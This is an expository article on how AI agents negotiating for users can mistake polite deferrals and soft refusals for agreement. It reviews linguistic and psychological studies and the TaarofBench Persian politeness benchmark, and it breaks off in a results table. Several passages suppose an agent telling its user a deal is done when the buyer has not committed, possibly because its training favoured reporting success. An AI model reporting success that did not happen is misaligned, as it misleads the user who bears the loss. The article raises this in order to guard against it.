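# Detecting polite non-commitment when AI agents negotiate on behalf of users

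## What counts as agreement, refusal and polite non-commitment

An AI agent that negotiates for someone is a program, today usually a large language model, that exchanges messages with another party about a price, a meeting or the terms of a contract. After each reply, it has to determine whether the other party has agreed, refused or done neither. A plain "yes" or "no" rarely causes trouble, but many replies are courteous and promise nothing. People have always had to distinguish such replies from real agreement, but when an agent negotiates, the person who bears the consequences may never see the reply. As of December 2026, no published test appears to look specifically at whether negotiating agents mistake polite replies for agreement, so most of the evidence comes from related cases.

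Suppose a user's agent offers her bicycle to a buyer for $1,000, and the buyer replies, "Sounds great, let me check with my partner and get back to you." The agent has not sold the bicycle. The buyer has praised the offer and mentioned a partner whose opinion matters, but has promised only to write again. The user is usually called the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent negotiates, and the buyer is called the counterparty, the person or agent on the other side.

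The buyer could have answered in many other ways, and what matters for the seller is how much each answer binds the buyer to.

| Class of reply | Sample reply to the $1,000 offer | What the buyer has committed to |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | "Yes, I'll take it for $1,000." | Buying at that price |
| Conditional acceptance | "I'll take it at $1,000 if you fit new brakes first." | Buying, once the seller meets the condition |
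| Interest | "Lovely bike, and the price seems fair." | Nothing |
| Deferral | "Let me talk to my partner and get back to you." | At most, another message |
| Acknowledgement | "Got it, $1,000, thanks." | Nothing; the message arrived |
| Soft refusal | "It's a beautiful bike, but we've had a lot of expenses this month." | Nothing; the buyer means no |

The reply in the example combines interest and deferral, which are both forms of polite non-commitment, a courteous reply that neither accepts nor openly refuses. It could also be a soft refusal. People often refuse this way, so the wording alone can't show whether the buyer has already decided against the bicycle.

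*Draft of DAMSL*, a 1997 manual by James Allen and Mark Core for labeling what each utterance does in a dialogue, sorts replies to an offer into accept, accept-part, maybe, reject-part, reject and hold. "Hold" is for a reply that leaves the decision open by asking a question or making a counter-proposal. "Maybe" is for a reply that explicitly says a definite answer is not possible yet. The manual's example of a maybe is "I'll have to think about it", but the label applies only if the speaker means this literally and is not politely rejecting the offer. A coder therefore has to know the speaker's intention before choosing the label. *Agreement*, the matching chapter in the manual's revision later that year, tells coders to mark only what a reply explicitly accepts or rejects. This rule is easier to apply, but on a strict reading the soft refusal in the table would not count as a rejection.

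Context can also turn nearly identical words into a yes. In *Guidelines for using ISO standard 24617-2*, the international standard for this kind of labelling, Bunt (2019) gives the example of an offer of coffee answered with "Some coffee would be great, thanks". That reply is an acceptance because of its form and because it directly follows an offer. "Sounds great" also directly follows an offer, but the second half of the buyer's sentence leaves the decision open. If the buyer had stopped at "Sounds great", the agent would have had more trouble telling whether the buyer had accepted.

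### Why people leave the no unsaid

Philosophers of language use the word implicature for what a speaker conveys beyond the literal meaning of the words. In the standard example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party and she answers that she has to work. She implies that she isn't going, which Alan has to infer from his question, her answer and the fact that going to a party is not work. If he had asked what she was doing that day, the same answer would have meant something else. Barb can also cancel the implicature by adding that she might be able to leave early, in which case she has not refused.

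In the bicycle example, an agent that reads the buyer's reply without the offer or the earlier messages lacks part of the evidence for what the buyer means. An inferred refusal is also provisional. A buyer who mentions expenses this month may add that next month would be fine, and an agent that had already recorded the reply as a refusal would be wrong.

The motive for this indirectness is face, which the sociologist Erving Goffman described in *Interaction Ritual* (1967) as the positive social value a person claims in an encounter, roughly their public self-respect. People protect their own face and usually the other person's as well. Goffman noted that street salesmen exploit this by acting in a way that will embarrass them unless the customer buys, so a reluctant customer may buy to spare them. A buyer who promises to check with a partner avoids the same discomfort without spending $1,000.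 Buyers plausibly learn to say it for that reason, whether or not they have a partner to check with.

### Two errors, and four places where one of them can arise

False agreement means treating a reply as acceptance when the counterparty has not committed. Missed agreement means treating a real acceptance as undecided or as a refusal. Missed agreement gets less attention, but an agent that has learned to distrust every friendly message will make this error often. Bunt warns annotators about sentences such as "I'll probably come around eight o'clock", where "probably" applies to the time and the speaker is definitely coming. Similarly, a buyer who replies to a bicycle listing with "I'll take it, I can probably pick it up around eight" has agreed to buy it. An agent that reads "probably" as doubt about the purchase and keeps advertising the bicycle misses a sale and may well annoy the buyer.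 Which error does more harm depends on the deal.

False agreement can arise at four points between the buyer's message and the user's loss. At one of them, the agent may mistake "Sounds great" for a yes. Better interpretation would help, and so would asking the buyer, "Shall I mark it as sold to you at $1,000?"

An agent may read a reply correctly but record it badly. Agents that negotiate over hours or days keep a record of which offers are open, accepted, rejected or withdrawn. If the only available values are "open" and "closed", the agent has to record a deferral as one or the other. If it keeps notes in prose, two rounds of summarising can shorten "buyer positive at $1,000, will confirm" to "buyer confirmed $1,000". Even a model that understood the original message perfectly would then act wrongly the next morning, because it would have only the note. It helps to give deferral its own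 value, store the buyer's exact words beside it, and change the status to accepted only after an explicit acceptance.

An agent can correctly interpret and record a reply but still send the user a message that begins "Good news, we have a buyer" when the other party hasn't agreed. To prevent this, someone has to check the message against the record, or the agent has to show the user the reply itself.

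Finally, an agent may accurately tell the user that the buyer is still thinking, but then act as if the buyer had accepted, taking down the advertisement and turning away a second buyer. The useful control here is to block steps that are hard to undo until the record shows an acceptance. This does not work if an earlier misreading has already put "accepted" in the record.

There is some evidence that current systems can understand the other side in a negotiation without acting effectively on that understanding. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents bargain over deals with several attributes and gave some of them information about the other side's preferences. Those agents modelled the preferences accurately and early in their reasoning, but they did not reliably get better deals. Opening offers shaped the final agreements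 more than the parties' actual priorities did. When the researchers required agents to state what they wanted in return for each concession, individual turns looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient. The study concerns what a counterparty wants rather than whether it has committed.

*Who Should Know What?* (2026) describes a negotiation between two copies of Claude Sonnet 5 over an item that was worth 41.4 to the buyer and cost the seller 35. The seller asked for 70. The buyer said that was too high and offered 32. The seller came down to 55, and the buyer accepted, although the price was 13.6 above its own valuation. A safeguard in the experiment blocked the trade, so both sides ended with nothing. Every message was explicitly labelled "propose" or "accept", so neither agent could have mistaken politeness for consent. The only error was the buyer's decision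 to accept, which labelling messages does not prevent.

### When does "no objection" mean yes?

Long before anyone built agents to negotiate sales, computational linguists studied how a listener knows that a proposal has been accepted. Walker (1996), in *Inferring Acceptance and Rejection in Dialogue by Default Rules of Inference*, collected 43 acceptances and 31 rejections, most of them from 55 conversations on a radio call-in show about personal finance. She excluded explicit forms such as "I agree" and studied other responses, such as "uh huh", a repetition of the host's last words, a paraphrase, or a caller simply moving on.

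She answers that such replies assert understanding and only implicate acceptance. The inference to acceptance rests on what she calls the collaborative principle, by which people in a problem-solving conversation signal a disagreement as soon as they notice one. The natural place to do so is right after the other person's proposal. If no objection comes then, the proposer may infer by default that the partner has accepted.

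Walker qualifies that inference by grading each belief according to its evidence. The lowest grade is "hypothesis", followed by "default" and, higher up, "linguistic", which is for beliefs supported by explicit words. When the host makes a proposal, the caller's acceptance is a hypothesis, and almost any reply without an objection raises it to a default. An "uh huh" is linguistic evidence that the caller was paying attention, but acceptance remains a default. A conclusion that depends on several assumptions gets the grade of the weakest one. In this model, "Got it, $1,000, thanks" is linguistic evidence that the buyer saw the price, but only default evidence that the buyer agreed to the sale. An agent that records only "accepted" loses the grade.

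Walker also found rejections that don't contain the word "no". One caller, advised to cash in an insurance policy, answered, "I wasn't considering cashing the policies, I was considering borrowing the money." This doesn't contradict the advice, so the host has to infer that the caller still holds the older intention and is rejecting the proposal. A speaker can also reject a statement by affirming something weaker. For example, someone told that there is a man in the garage might reply that there is *something* in the garage. "Sounds great" arguably works the same way when the speaker could have said the stronger "I'll take it", though this extends Walker's idea. In real conversations, she found this pattern only when speakers were rejecting assertions, not proposals.

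Di Eugenio, Moore and colleagues (1998), in *An Empirical Investigation of Proposals in Collaborative Dialogues*, studied typed conversations, which are closer to what an agent sees. In 24 dialogues, pairs of people furnished a house together, each with a private budget and a private list of furniture. They pooled their money, and both had to agree to every purchase. To determine when mentioning an item amounts to proposing it, the researchers asked whether the partners had exchanged enough information to make a decision. "I have a blue sofa for 300" at the start of a conversation is tentative, because nobody yet knows what the other person has. Once the partner has disclosed a yellow sofa at 350, the blue one becomes a real candidate, and the partner then commits to it by saying "yours sounds good".

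In the furniture game, "sounds good" settles the matter because the players can see both prices, share a budget and have nobody else to consult. Of the 32 offers that a player later committed to, 25 came when there was already enough information to decide. The other seven were tentative, and in six of those the players supplied the missing facts before anyone committed. In the bicycle sale, "sounds great" does not settle the matter, because a buyer who still has to ask a partner is at that tentative stage, however warm the wording.

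In the same study, two coders independently labelled 482 utterances, and the researchers measured their agreement using kappa, a statistic that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was only .54 for whether an utterance accepted, rejected or held a proposal, and dialogue researchers at the time discounted anything below .67. Di Eugenio and colleagues wrote that if human coders cannot reliably do this, "the prospect of automating this process is grim". They also questioned analyses that rest on one coder's judgement, naming Walker's, though she had listed the small corpus and her own classification as limits. Language models have since made the general pessimism about machines outdated, but the disagreement among humans is harder to dismiss because it means that the correct label is sometimes unclear even to careful readers who have the transcript.

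The coders did better, at .72, on whether an utterance committed the speaker to a specific action. This suggests that it is more useful for an agent to ask what the person has undertaken to do. The bicycle buyer has undertaken to write again, which is hard to interpret as a sale. *The agreement process*, a later paper by Di Eugenio, Jordan and colleagues, defines agreement along these lines, as the process by which collaborators reach joint commitment on a joint action.

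Both research groups studied people who were trying to solve a problem together, and treating silence as consent by default depends on that. Callers object to bad advice because keeping quiet would lose them money. In the furniture game, only two of the 15 fully formed proposals that drew no direct commitment went entirely unanswered, both in one conversation between partners with a markedly uncooperative style. A buyer who finds $1,000 too much, however, has a reason to keep quiet. Objecting would be awkward and might start a round of haggling, while a friendly reply is easy. Goffman described the mutual acceptance that keeps conversations smooth as "working" rather than "real", a willingness to pay lip service to judgements one does not share. He meant acceptance of how people present themselves, not of offers, but the description fits a courteous buyer's silence about the price. The missing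 objection is then weak evidence of consent, since the buyer would have kept quiet whether or not the price was acceptable.

Text also lacks the tone of voice that Walker's listeners could rely on. On the radio, a repetition that accepted the host's advice usually ended on a level or falling tone, and one that questioned it ended on a rise. Bunt lets annotators read ahead in a conversation before they label a reply, but an agent deciding whether to keep the advertisement up cannot. However, his guidelines contain a default that suits the agent's position better than Walker's does. "Accept offer" and "decline offer" fall under a broader label, "address offer", and an annotator without real evidence for either specific label should choose the broader one. For the bicycle, the agent would record that the buyer has replied and the offer is still open.

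## How people refuse without saying no, and when listeners miss it

The safe course for an agent is to keep a doubtful offer open. People in conversation can usually do more, because they recognise refusals in which nobody says no, sometimes before the other person has spoken. Two kinds of research on how they do this have produced results that seem to conflict. Conversation analysts, who study detailed transcripts of recorded talk, find that indirect refusals follow a regular pattern and that listeners respond to it readily. Psychologists who ask people to interpret short written stories find that polite wording leaves readers divided about how bad the news is. An agent reading typed replies is in much the same position as those readers, without the pauses and tones of voice on which the conversation analysts' findings partly rest.

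### The shape of an ordinary refusal

In the 1980s and 1990s, many courses meant to prevent date rape taught young women to refuse unwanted sex with a plain "no" and no explanation. Kitzinger and Frith (1999) objected in *Just say no?* that people hardly ever refuse anything that way. They drew on other analysts' recordings of everyday invitations and requests. People usually accept at once and in a few words, often before the invitation is finished. When they refuse, they tend to delay, begin with a word such as "well", soften the refusal with thanks, a compliment or an apology, and give a reason. They usually say that they can't accept, rather than that they don't want to, so nobody is to blame. One woman, invited for coffee, breathed out, said "Well that's awfully sweet of you", said she doubted she could make it, and explained that she was running an advertisement in the paper and had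 to stay near the phone.

Conversation analysts call an acceptance the "preferred" response and a refusal the "dispreferred" one, a pattern known as preference organisation. The terms describe the form of a reply, not anyone's wishes. Someone who dreads a dinner party but accepts with "Lovely, what time?" has still given a preferred response.

The bicycle buyer's reply includes a compliment and a reason outside the buyer's control. Both are signs of a refusal, but an undecided buyer would write the same thing.

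We can tell that listeners understand indirect refusals from what they do next. In one recording, a speaker offers to show someone a few things on a computer and perhaps teach them some programming. The other person pauses, then says, "Well I don't know if I'd wanna get all that involved." The first speaker replies that it's really interesting, an attempt to persuade that only makes sense if that speaker has heard a refusal. In another exchange, a woman invites a friend to lunch, is told only that she is "real sweet", and asks whether the friend has something else on. Listeners can also take silence as a negative answer. A caller who asks whether someone will be in the office on Monday hears nothing for two seconds and then supplies the answer, "Probably not". When four-year-olds in Aberdeen made over 100 requests, many of their parents' refusals did not contain the word "no".

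Even a "yes" may convey reluctance. In another of Kitzinger and Frith's examples, a speaker asks someone to telephone a third person that night and gets a drawn-out "yeah". After a short pause, the first speaker says "please", apparently pleading with someone who has just agreed. Kitzinger and Frith explain the plea by contrasting this "yeah" with real acceptances, which are quick and firm. They describe the "yeah" as delayed, but their transcript marks no gap before it, so any sign of reluctance must have been in the delivery. The "please" could also be simple emphasis. Still, this example is more worrying for an agent than the others, because a written log would show a request followed by "yeah".

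Kitzinger and Frith's data came from focus groups with 58 female school and university students, who talked about how they refused sex or would refuse it. Relatively few reported feeling able to give a clear and direct no. They said a flat refusal would feel rude or arrogant, or make them feel foolish. They recommended compliments such as "it's very flattering of you to ask", excuses such as illness and, very often, postponement, such as "maybe sometime in the future". Postponement has the same form as the bicycle buyer's promise to get back to the seller, and these women described it as a way of saying no.

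Kitzinger and Frith relied on focus-group accounts of refusing sex, and knew of no research on recordings of real sexual refusals. They therefore argue by analogy from recorded refusals of everyday invitations, such as to coffee, to refusals under pressure for sex, and support the analogy by showing how closely the women's descriptions match the recorded pattern. They conclude that people can understand a refusal that doesn't contain "no", and that insisting on the word does harm because it implies that every other refusal is open to doubt. They also find it implausible that men fail to understand such refusals, since the same men use and recognise them in the rest of their lives.

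In a note to their article, they write that conversation analysts do not know what the person offered the computer lesson intended, and claim only that the other speaker reacted as if to a refusal. But if a listener mistakes a refusal for a yes and nobody corrects the mistake, an analyst who relies on the listener's reaction will see an acceptance. So the recordings include many cases in which indirect refusals worked, but they do not show how often such refusals fail.

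### Hearing the no and pressing on

A listener may also understand a refusal but not accept it. In a British trial, family doctors offered patients with obesity a free referral to weight-management services, and researchers analysed recordings of 226 of the consultations. When patients declined, some doctors gave more information or repeated the offer. This did not change the patients' minds, but it made the consultations longer and left patients frustrated, offended or angry. Doctors who accepted the refusal and closed the consultation avoided these problems.

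The doctors who pressed on were already treating the first answer as a no, so interpreting it better would have done little to help them. Likewise, an agent that reports a lukewarm reply as a deal may have read the reply correctly but reported success because its training or instructions favoured success.

The consultations also give some idea of the harm that chasing a soft refusal can do. A seller's agent that sends the bicycle buyer three reminders may lose the buyer's goodwill. However, the doctors chose when to press, so the patients they pressed may have differed from the others. The doctors were also repeating a free offer that they could not improve, whereas a seller can change the offer to answer the buyer's stated reason, by lowering the price or fitting new brakes.

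### How much a pause or a "well" is worth

To use these cues, an agent would need to know how reliable they are. In *The Timing and Construction of Preference*, Kendrick and Torreira (2015) measured them in 185 telephone calls from collections that conversation analysts have used for decades. They timed 195 replies to invitations, offers, requests, suggestions and proposals. Of these, 123 were acceptances and 72 were refusals, so a listener with no other information about a reply could put the chance of a refusal at 37%.

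The start of a reply predicted refusal considerably better. A reply that began with "well" had a 0.78 probability of being a refusal, compared with 0.67 for "um" or "uhm" and 0.60 for an audible breath. The probability was 0.21 when a reply had none of these. But only 29% of refusals began with "well", so an agent that relied on that word alone would miss most of them.

Kendrick and Torreira found that timing was a weaker cue than the earlier literature had led them to expect. The most common gap before the first word of a reply was about a quarter of a second for both acceptances and refusals. The two separated only after roughly 700 milliseconds, with 25% of refusals starting that late compared with 8.9% of acceptances, or about 18 refusals and 11 acceptances. These counts don't support their claim that very late replies are refusals "with very few exceptions". Shorter delays were still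 somewhat informative, because after about 300 milliseconds an unqualified yes became less likely and the listener could expect either a no or a qualified yes.

Kendrick and Torreira classed a reply as an acceptance if any part of it accepted, and otherwise as a refusal. A woman who answered an invitation by calling her host a real sweetheart therefore counted as refusing. Another, who said "okay" and then began to explain that she had a few things to do, counted as accepting. By this rule the bicycle buyer's deferral would be a refusal, so the figure of 0.78 is better read as the chance that the speaker has not accepted. A research assistant with no training in conversation analysis applied the rule to a fifth of the replies and reached a kappa of .69, well above the .54 that Di Eugenio and colleagues' coders reached when separating accepting, rejecting and holding. A rule with only two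 outcomes is probably easier to apply, but it leaves out holding, the category that a negotiating agent most needs.

Listeners seem to adjust their expectations during a silence. Bögels, Kendrick and Levinson (2015), in *Never Say No … How the Brain Interprets the Pregnant Pause in Conversation*, recorded the electrical activity of people's brains as they listened to short dialogues in which the answer came either 300 or 1,000 milliseconds after the question. A fast "no" produced a larger N400, a response typical of unexpected words, than a fast "yes" did. This difference disappeared when the answers were slower. *The significance of silence*, an abstract on the same work, says that people expect an immediate answer to be positive and that this expectation fades as they wait.

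Silence can also mean that a cooperative answer is coming, if the person has already resisted what the other is proposing. Researchers found this in British and American recordings of mediators talking to potential clients, police negotiators and emergency call-takers talking to suicidal people, and salespeople talking to customers. Face again explains the delay. Someone who has just dismissed an idea would seem to be giving in if they agreed at once, and a gap lets them present the agreement as a separate decision.

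To interpret a pause in haggling, an agent has to know what the other party has already rejected. A buyer who has turned down $1,100 and then $1,050 may go quiet at $1,000 because they are about to say yes. An agent that has learned from replies to first-time invitations that hesitation means no might cut the price again unnecessarily, or drop the buyer and miss the agreement.

### When "some people hated it" means everyone did

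The psychological experiments study a different kind of softening, in which a speaker understates bad news. A listener who hears that some students stayed on campus will usually infer that others left, because a speaker who knew that all had stayed would have said so. Linguists call this a scalar inference, since "some" and "all" lie on a scale from weaker to stronger. The inference depends on the speaker trying to be informative, and a speaker who is trying to be kind may say "some" when "all" is true.

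Bonnefon, Feeney and Villejoubert (2009), in *When some is actually all*, tested this on 53 students in Toulouse. In one story, the five other members of the student's poetry club have discussed the student's poem in private, and one of them confides that "some people loved your poem" or that "some people hated your poem". Each student read one story with good news and one with bad, and then said whether it was possible that everyone had loved or hated the work. When the news was good, 83% ruled this out, making the usual inference that "some" means "not all". When it was bad, 58% did. Fourteen students made the inference only for good news, one made it only for bad news, and more than half made it both times. Politeness therefore made the inference less common, but most students still made it.

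One possible explanation had nothing to do with politeness. If a few people hate a poem, the poet may already have enough reason to drop it and may not care whether the rest hated it too. The next experiment, with 120 students in Durham, therefore varied whose feelings were at stake. Some students imagined that they had cooked a chili or organised a trip, and others that they had eaten in a restaurant or joined somebody else's trip. They rated from 1 to 10 how likely the speaker was to say "some" if she knew all six other people had hated it, or loved it. For the student's own chili or trip, the average was 5.6 for hated and 4.1 for loved. For someone else's, it was 4.3 and 3.9, a difference small enough to be chance. The contrast between the groups was only just statistically significant.

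In a third experiment, 50 students judged speakers who said "some" while knowing the true number. When all six people had hated the speech or the chili, students rated "some" as inaccurate and dishonest but also as kind, scoring its kindness at 7.3 out of 10, against 5.7 when only three had hated it. For good news the pattern reversed, and students thought a speaker unkind for saying that "some" had loved something when all six had. Readers evidently know that people give up precision for kindness. A mathematical model of a polite speaker makes this trade-off explicit.

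People also use words that look like estimates of probability to be polite. Bonnefon and colleagues cite Youmans, who counted some 500 such words in American conversations and found that speakers used about four in ten to protect someone's face. A buyer who writes "I might possibly struggle with $1,000" may be certain that they won't pay it. An agent that reads "might possibly" as a 30% chance of trouble could therefore mistake a polite refusal for real uncertainty.

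Reaching the pessimistic interpretation seems to take effort. In *Processing Scalar Inferences in Face-Threatening Contexts*, Bonnefon, De Neys and Feeney (2011) gave similar stories to 356 students in Leuven and had about half of them hold a pattern of four dots in memory while they answered. Among students given bad news, 55% of those without the memory task thought that everyone might have hated the speech or the trip, compared with 44% of those with it. When students without the memory task got bad news, those who allowed for the worst took 13.9 seconds on average to answer, compared with 10.2 seconds for those who ruled it out. The difference in time was small for good news. This suggests that distracted listeners are more likely to accept the comfortable interpretation.

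Bonnefon, introducing eight further experiments, argues that such uncertainty can lead to costly misunderstandings. The bicycle seller could easily face one. Suppose a friend shows the listing to six cyclists and reports that some of them thought it was expensive. The seller should wait for another buyer if two of them thought so, but lower the price if all six did. A tactful friend would use the same sentence in both cases, and would be more tempted to be tactful when the news was worse. The students were rating invented stories and nobody lost any money, so their ratings make this danger plausible but don't show how often such misunderstandings occur or how much they cost.

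The eight experiments tested whether a long pause before a statement, or "well" at the start of it, helps listeners interpret it. Pauses helped more. They appeared to make people specifically expect bad news, whereas "well" seemed only to make them think harder. In the telephone calls, however, an opening "well" indicated a refusal more reliably than a late start did. Judging how many people hated a speech is a different task from judging whether someone will come to dinner, but listeners may still rely on pauses more than the evidence from real calls justifies.

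### Misunderstood, or understood and disbelieved?

Mazzarella, Trouche and colleagues (2018), in *Believing What You're Told*, accept that bad news changes people's answers but dispute the explanation. The students had to say whether it was possible that everyone hated the speech, which is a question about what happened, not about what the speaker meant. A reader can understand that the speaker means "not everyone" and still suspect that everyone did. On this view, politeness makes listeners doubt the speaker even though they understand the message.

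To separate understanding from belief, Mazzarella and colleagues showed the speaker's sentence on one screen and the question on the next, and timed how long people spent on each. Their first study analysed answers from 292 people recruited online. Participants read a story in which Denise, who had been in the audience for their speech, told them either that some people hated it or that some people loved it. Of those given bad news, 45% thought that everyone might have hated it. Of those given good news, 32% thought that everyone might have loved it. In a second study with 294 people, the story added that Denise had spoken to everyone in the audience. The figure for good news fell to 12.5%, so most people now took "some people loved it" to mean that not everyone had. But 45% of those given bad news still thought that everyone might have hated the speech, even though Denise's "some" implied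 that not everyone had.

The reading times fit this account but don't prove it, and they are weaker evidence than the logical point about the question. People spent about three seconds on Denise's sentence whatever it contained. In both studies, they then took significantly longer over the question after bad news than after good. After bad news, those who feared the worst took longer over the question, at 5.6 seconds against 4.6 in the second study. The evidence that the extra time came specifically from them fell just short of the usual threshold for significance in both studies, although a separate analysis of the second found that slow answers after bad news were associated with fearing the worst. Equal reading times for Denise's sentence also don't rule out a difference in understanding, since a reader can click to the next screen and keep thinking about the last one.

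An agent can use the distinction whichever side is right. "The buyer says she has to ask her partner" reports a message, while "The buyer will probably come back" is a judgement about whether to believe it. If the agent mixes the two in its notes, the user cannot tell which part came from the buyer.

In their first study, Mazzarella and colleagues also asked what Denise meant in practice. The reader had just told her they were thinking of giving the speech to another group. After "some people hated your speech", only 7% thought she meant that they should go ahead. The other 93% agreed on her advice, though they were almost evenly split on whether everyone might have hated the speech. After "some people loved your speech", 64% thought she was encouraging them to repeat it and 36% thought she was not. This result is the closest in these experiments to the bicycle buyer's "Sounds great", because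 Denise gives moderate praise instead of a yes or no to someone who has a decision to make.

Terkourafi, Weissman and Roy (2020), in *Different scalar terms are affected by face differently*, raise a more basic objection, that the earlier experiments changed the key word along with the situation. "Hated" is more harsh than "loved" is warm, and "some people loved your poem" can itself be a gentle way of saying that others didn't. The researchers therefore kept each sentence the same and changed the story around it. For example, "You have a good sense of rhythm" is said by a guitar teacher eager for new students in one version, and muttered after a silence by a notoriously strict competition judge in another. The 162 participants rated how likely it was that the speaker meant the stronger term, here "excellent". Across eight types of expression, the threatening stories made no reliable difference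 to the ratings.

This weakens the general claim that awkward situations cancel the inference from "some" to "not all" more than it weakens the narrower claim about concealed bad news. In the guitar story, the stronger word would be a compliment, which a polite judge has no reason to hide, whereas in the experiments with "hated" the stronger word would hurt. An agent negotiating a sale meets both situations. A buyer may call a price "a bit high" when it is impossible, and may call a bicycle "nice" with no intention of buying it.

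### What a typed reply keeps

Most of the cues in the recordings reach an agent in some altered form, or not at all.

| Cue in speech | What the agent sees | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Silence before the answer | The time between messages, if the system passes it on | People also reply late because they are at work |
| "Well" or "um" | The word, if the writer types it | Many writers leave it out, so its absence means little |
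| A breath, or a flat or drawn-out "yeah" | At most, the word "yeah" | Reluctance looks like acceptance |
| A compliment or thanks | The full wording | Interested buyers are complimentary too |
| A reason for not accepting yet | The full wording | The reason may be true, and temporary |

A slow reply can signal refusal in text messages too. Rendle-Short (2015) examined 329 text-message exchanges in *Dispreferred responses when texting* and found that replies to requests or invitations that took more than a minute were much more likely to be a no than a yes. A minute is unlikely to be the right threshold for email or a marketplace inbox, which people may check only once a day. The agent would have to compare each delay with that person's usual reply time, which it may have to estimate from only two or three messages. If the counterparty is another agent, the delay may reflect only a busy server.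 Many systems also give the model the words of a conversation without the times, so it can't detect delays at all.

Text preserves the compliment and the reason in full, but undecided people give both, as do people who are refusing. Text loses the vocal signs of a grudging "yeah", which increases the risk of false agreement in particular. Asking "Shall I mark it as sold to you at $1,000?" replaces some of the lost information, because the buyer then has to give a firmer yes or find another way to avoid committing. Conventions also vary between languages. In Persian ritual politeness, for example, people may refuse an offer that they mean to accept. The evidence here comes mostly from speakers of English, French and Dutch.

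The recordings and the experiments conflict less than they seem to because they address different questions. Conversation analysts study whether a listener notices that someone is declining, while the experiments with "some" mostly test how far people think a softened statement understates the truth. When Mazzarella and colleagues asked about both, readers of bad news agreed on the practical advice but disagreed about how many people the news referred to. A seller who hears "it's a beautiful bike, but we've had a lot of expenses this month" may likewise understand that the buyer is declining without knowing whether $900 would change the answer.

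The findings on praise are harder to reconcile. In the telephone calls, speakers treated a compliment given instead of an answer as a refusal, but nearly two-thirds of the online readers took moderate praise as encouragement. The friend who was told she was "real sweet" also heard a hesitation and a tone of voice, and could immediately ask what was wrong. The readers had only one printed sentence and couldn't ask Denise about it. That difference in evidence might explain the whole disagreement, but no experiment here played a reply to one group and showed the same reply as text to another.

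Neither method establishes whether the listeners were right. The analysts decline to guess what a speaker intended, and Denise is fictional, so she had no actual intention to check against. Sales offer a partial check, since after a week the buyer has either come back with $1,000 or has not. Researchers could collect real deferrals, ask people and agents to predict the outcome, and count how often they wrongly predict a sale and how often they wrongly predict none. This would measure how well a reply predicts a sale, which is what the seller wants to know. It would only roughly measure what the buyer meant when writing the reply, because some buyers who meant to return would have changed their minds.

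## Ritual politeness in Persian: the TaarofBench test and training experiment

To score how well a listener interprets a polite reply, researchers have to know what the speaker meant, and with most such replies they can only guess. The Persian convention of taarof partly avoids this problem. People make offers and refusals out of courtesy, and both sides know that the words may not be meant. For example, a guest declines tea she wants, then accepts it when the host insists. Native speakers largely agree on what should come next, so researchers can specify the expected response in advance and check whether a language model gives it.

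The convention is sometimes described as a set number of refusals. *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat, 2026) describes a guest who refuses food twice and accepts the third offer. Cultural Atlas' *Iranian Culture* is looser, advising visitors to protest politely each time a host offers another serving, and then to accept. A polite refusal at an Iranian table can therefore mean either yes or no. The host will take the first refusals as politeness, so a visitor who really has had enough may need to be firm.

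*We Politely Insist* (Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) opens with a taxi driver who tells his passenger at the end of a ride, "Be my guest this time." A foreign passenger might thank him and get out, but an Iranian would recognise the offer as a courtesy and insist on paying. If an AI agent settling the fare for the passenger took the driver at his word, it would record the fare as waived and tell the user that nothing is owed. This would be a false agreement, because the driver never committed to a free ride and still expects to be paid.

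Taarof can also lead an agent to mistake a polite refusal for a real one. Suppose the agent selling the bicycle offers to include a lock, and an Iranian buyer replies that the seller is far too kind and she couldn't possibly accept. If the agent then drops the lock from the deal, the buyer may lose something she wanted and was about to accept.

### How the benchmark works

Sadr and colleagues built TaarofBench, a set of 450 role-play scenarios covering 12 topics, including gifts, invitations, compliments and payment. Each scenario gives a place, two roles, sometimes a little background, and one line spoken by the other person, and the model writes the reply. The researchers identified 30 types of taarof in 15 academic and cultural sources and wrote scenarios around them. GPT-4 then produced two variations on each scenario, changing details such as the setting and roles but keeping the expected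 behaviour. The paper gives the number of original scenarios as both 100 and 150, but only 150 fits the total. Five native Persian speakers with backgrounds in language technology, linguistics and the social sciences reviewed every scenario.

Persian manners call for taarof in about 70% of the scenarios, and in the other 30% it would be out of place. In one of the latter, an employee brings a traditional tea to a meeting and invites the chief executive to try some, and declining could seem disrespectful. A model that always accepts or always declines offers can't get both this scenario and the taxi one right.

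GPT-4 also judged whether each reply met the expected behaviour, given the scenario and a note of what that behaviour was. The researchers labelled 50 replies by hand, and their labels matched GPT-4's on 94% of them.

The TaarofBench study tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 8B further trained on Persian text. For comparison, 33 people answered 30 of the scenarios. Eleven were native Persian speakers, 11 were heritage speakers (people with a family connection to the language), and 11 were not Iranian.

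| Who replied | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| The five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

Where taarof was expected, the models did about as well as people who had not grown up with it. Llama 3, one of the smallest models, scored highest. Even native speakers didn't give the expected answer almost one time in five, so some of the "errors" are probably reasonable replies that the marking scheme did not allow for.

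The models' high scores in the last column are weak evidence that they understand taarof, because someone who had never heard of it and took every offer literally would also do well there. That person would do badly where taarof was expected, as both the models and the non-Iranians did. General politeness wasn't enough either. An automatic classifier rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% of its replies met Persian expectations where taarof was called for.

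When the researchers translated the taarof scenarios into Persian, DeepSeek V3's score rose from 36.6% to 68.6% and GPT-4o's rose by 33 points, even though the English versions had also specified that the scene was in Iran. The models had evidently learned much more about taarof than their English answers reflected. An agent that writes to an Iranian counterparty in English would therefore be using the language in which these models scored lower.

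### Training a model to reply as expected

Sadr and colleagues then tried to improve Llama 3 8B in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, a model trains further on examples of good replies, which makes it more likely to write similar ones. Direct preference optimisation uses pairs of replies to the same scenario, one acceptable and one not. It raises the probability of the acceptable reply relative to the other, using the original model's probabilities as the baseline.

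The researchers set aside 105 scenarios for testing and trained on material from the remaining 345. They kept each original scenario and its two variations in the same set, so no test scenario was a reworded training scenario. The training data consisted of 532 labelled replies. Some came from the five models, and the rest were good or bad examples that GPT-4 wrote and the researchers filtered by hand.

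| Version of Llama 3 8B | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
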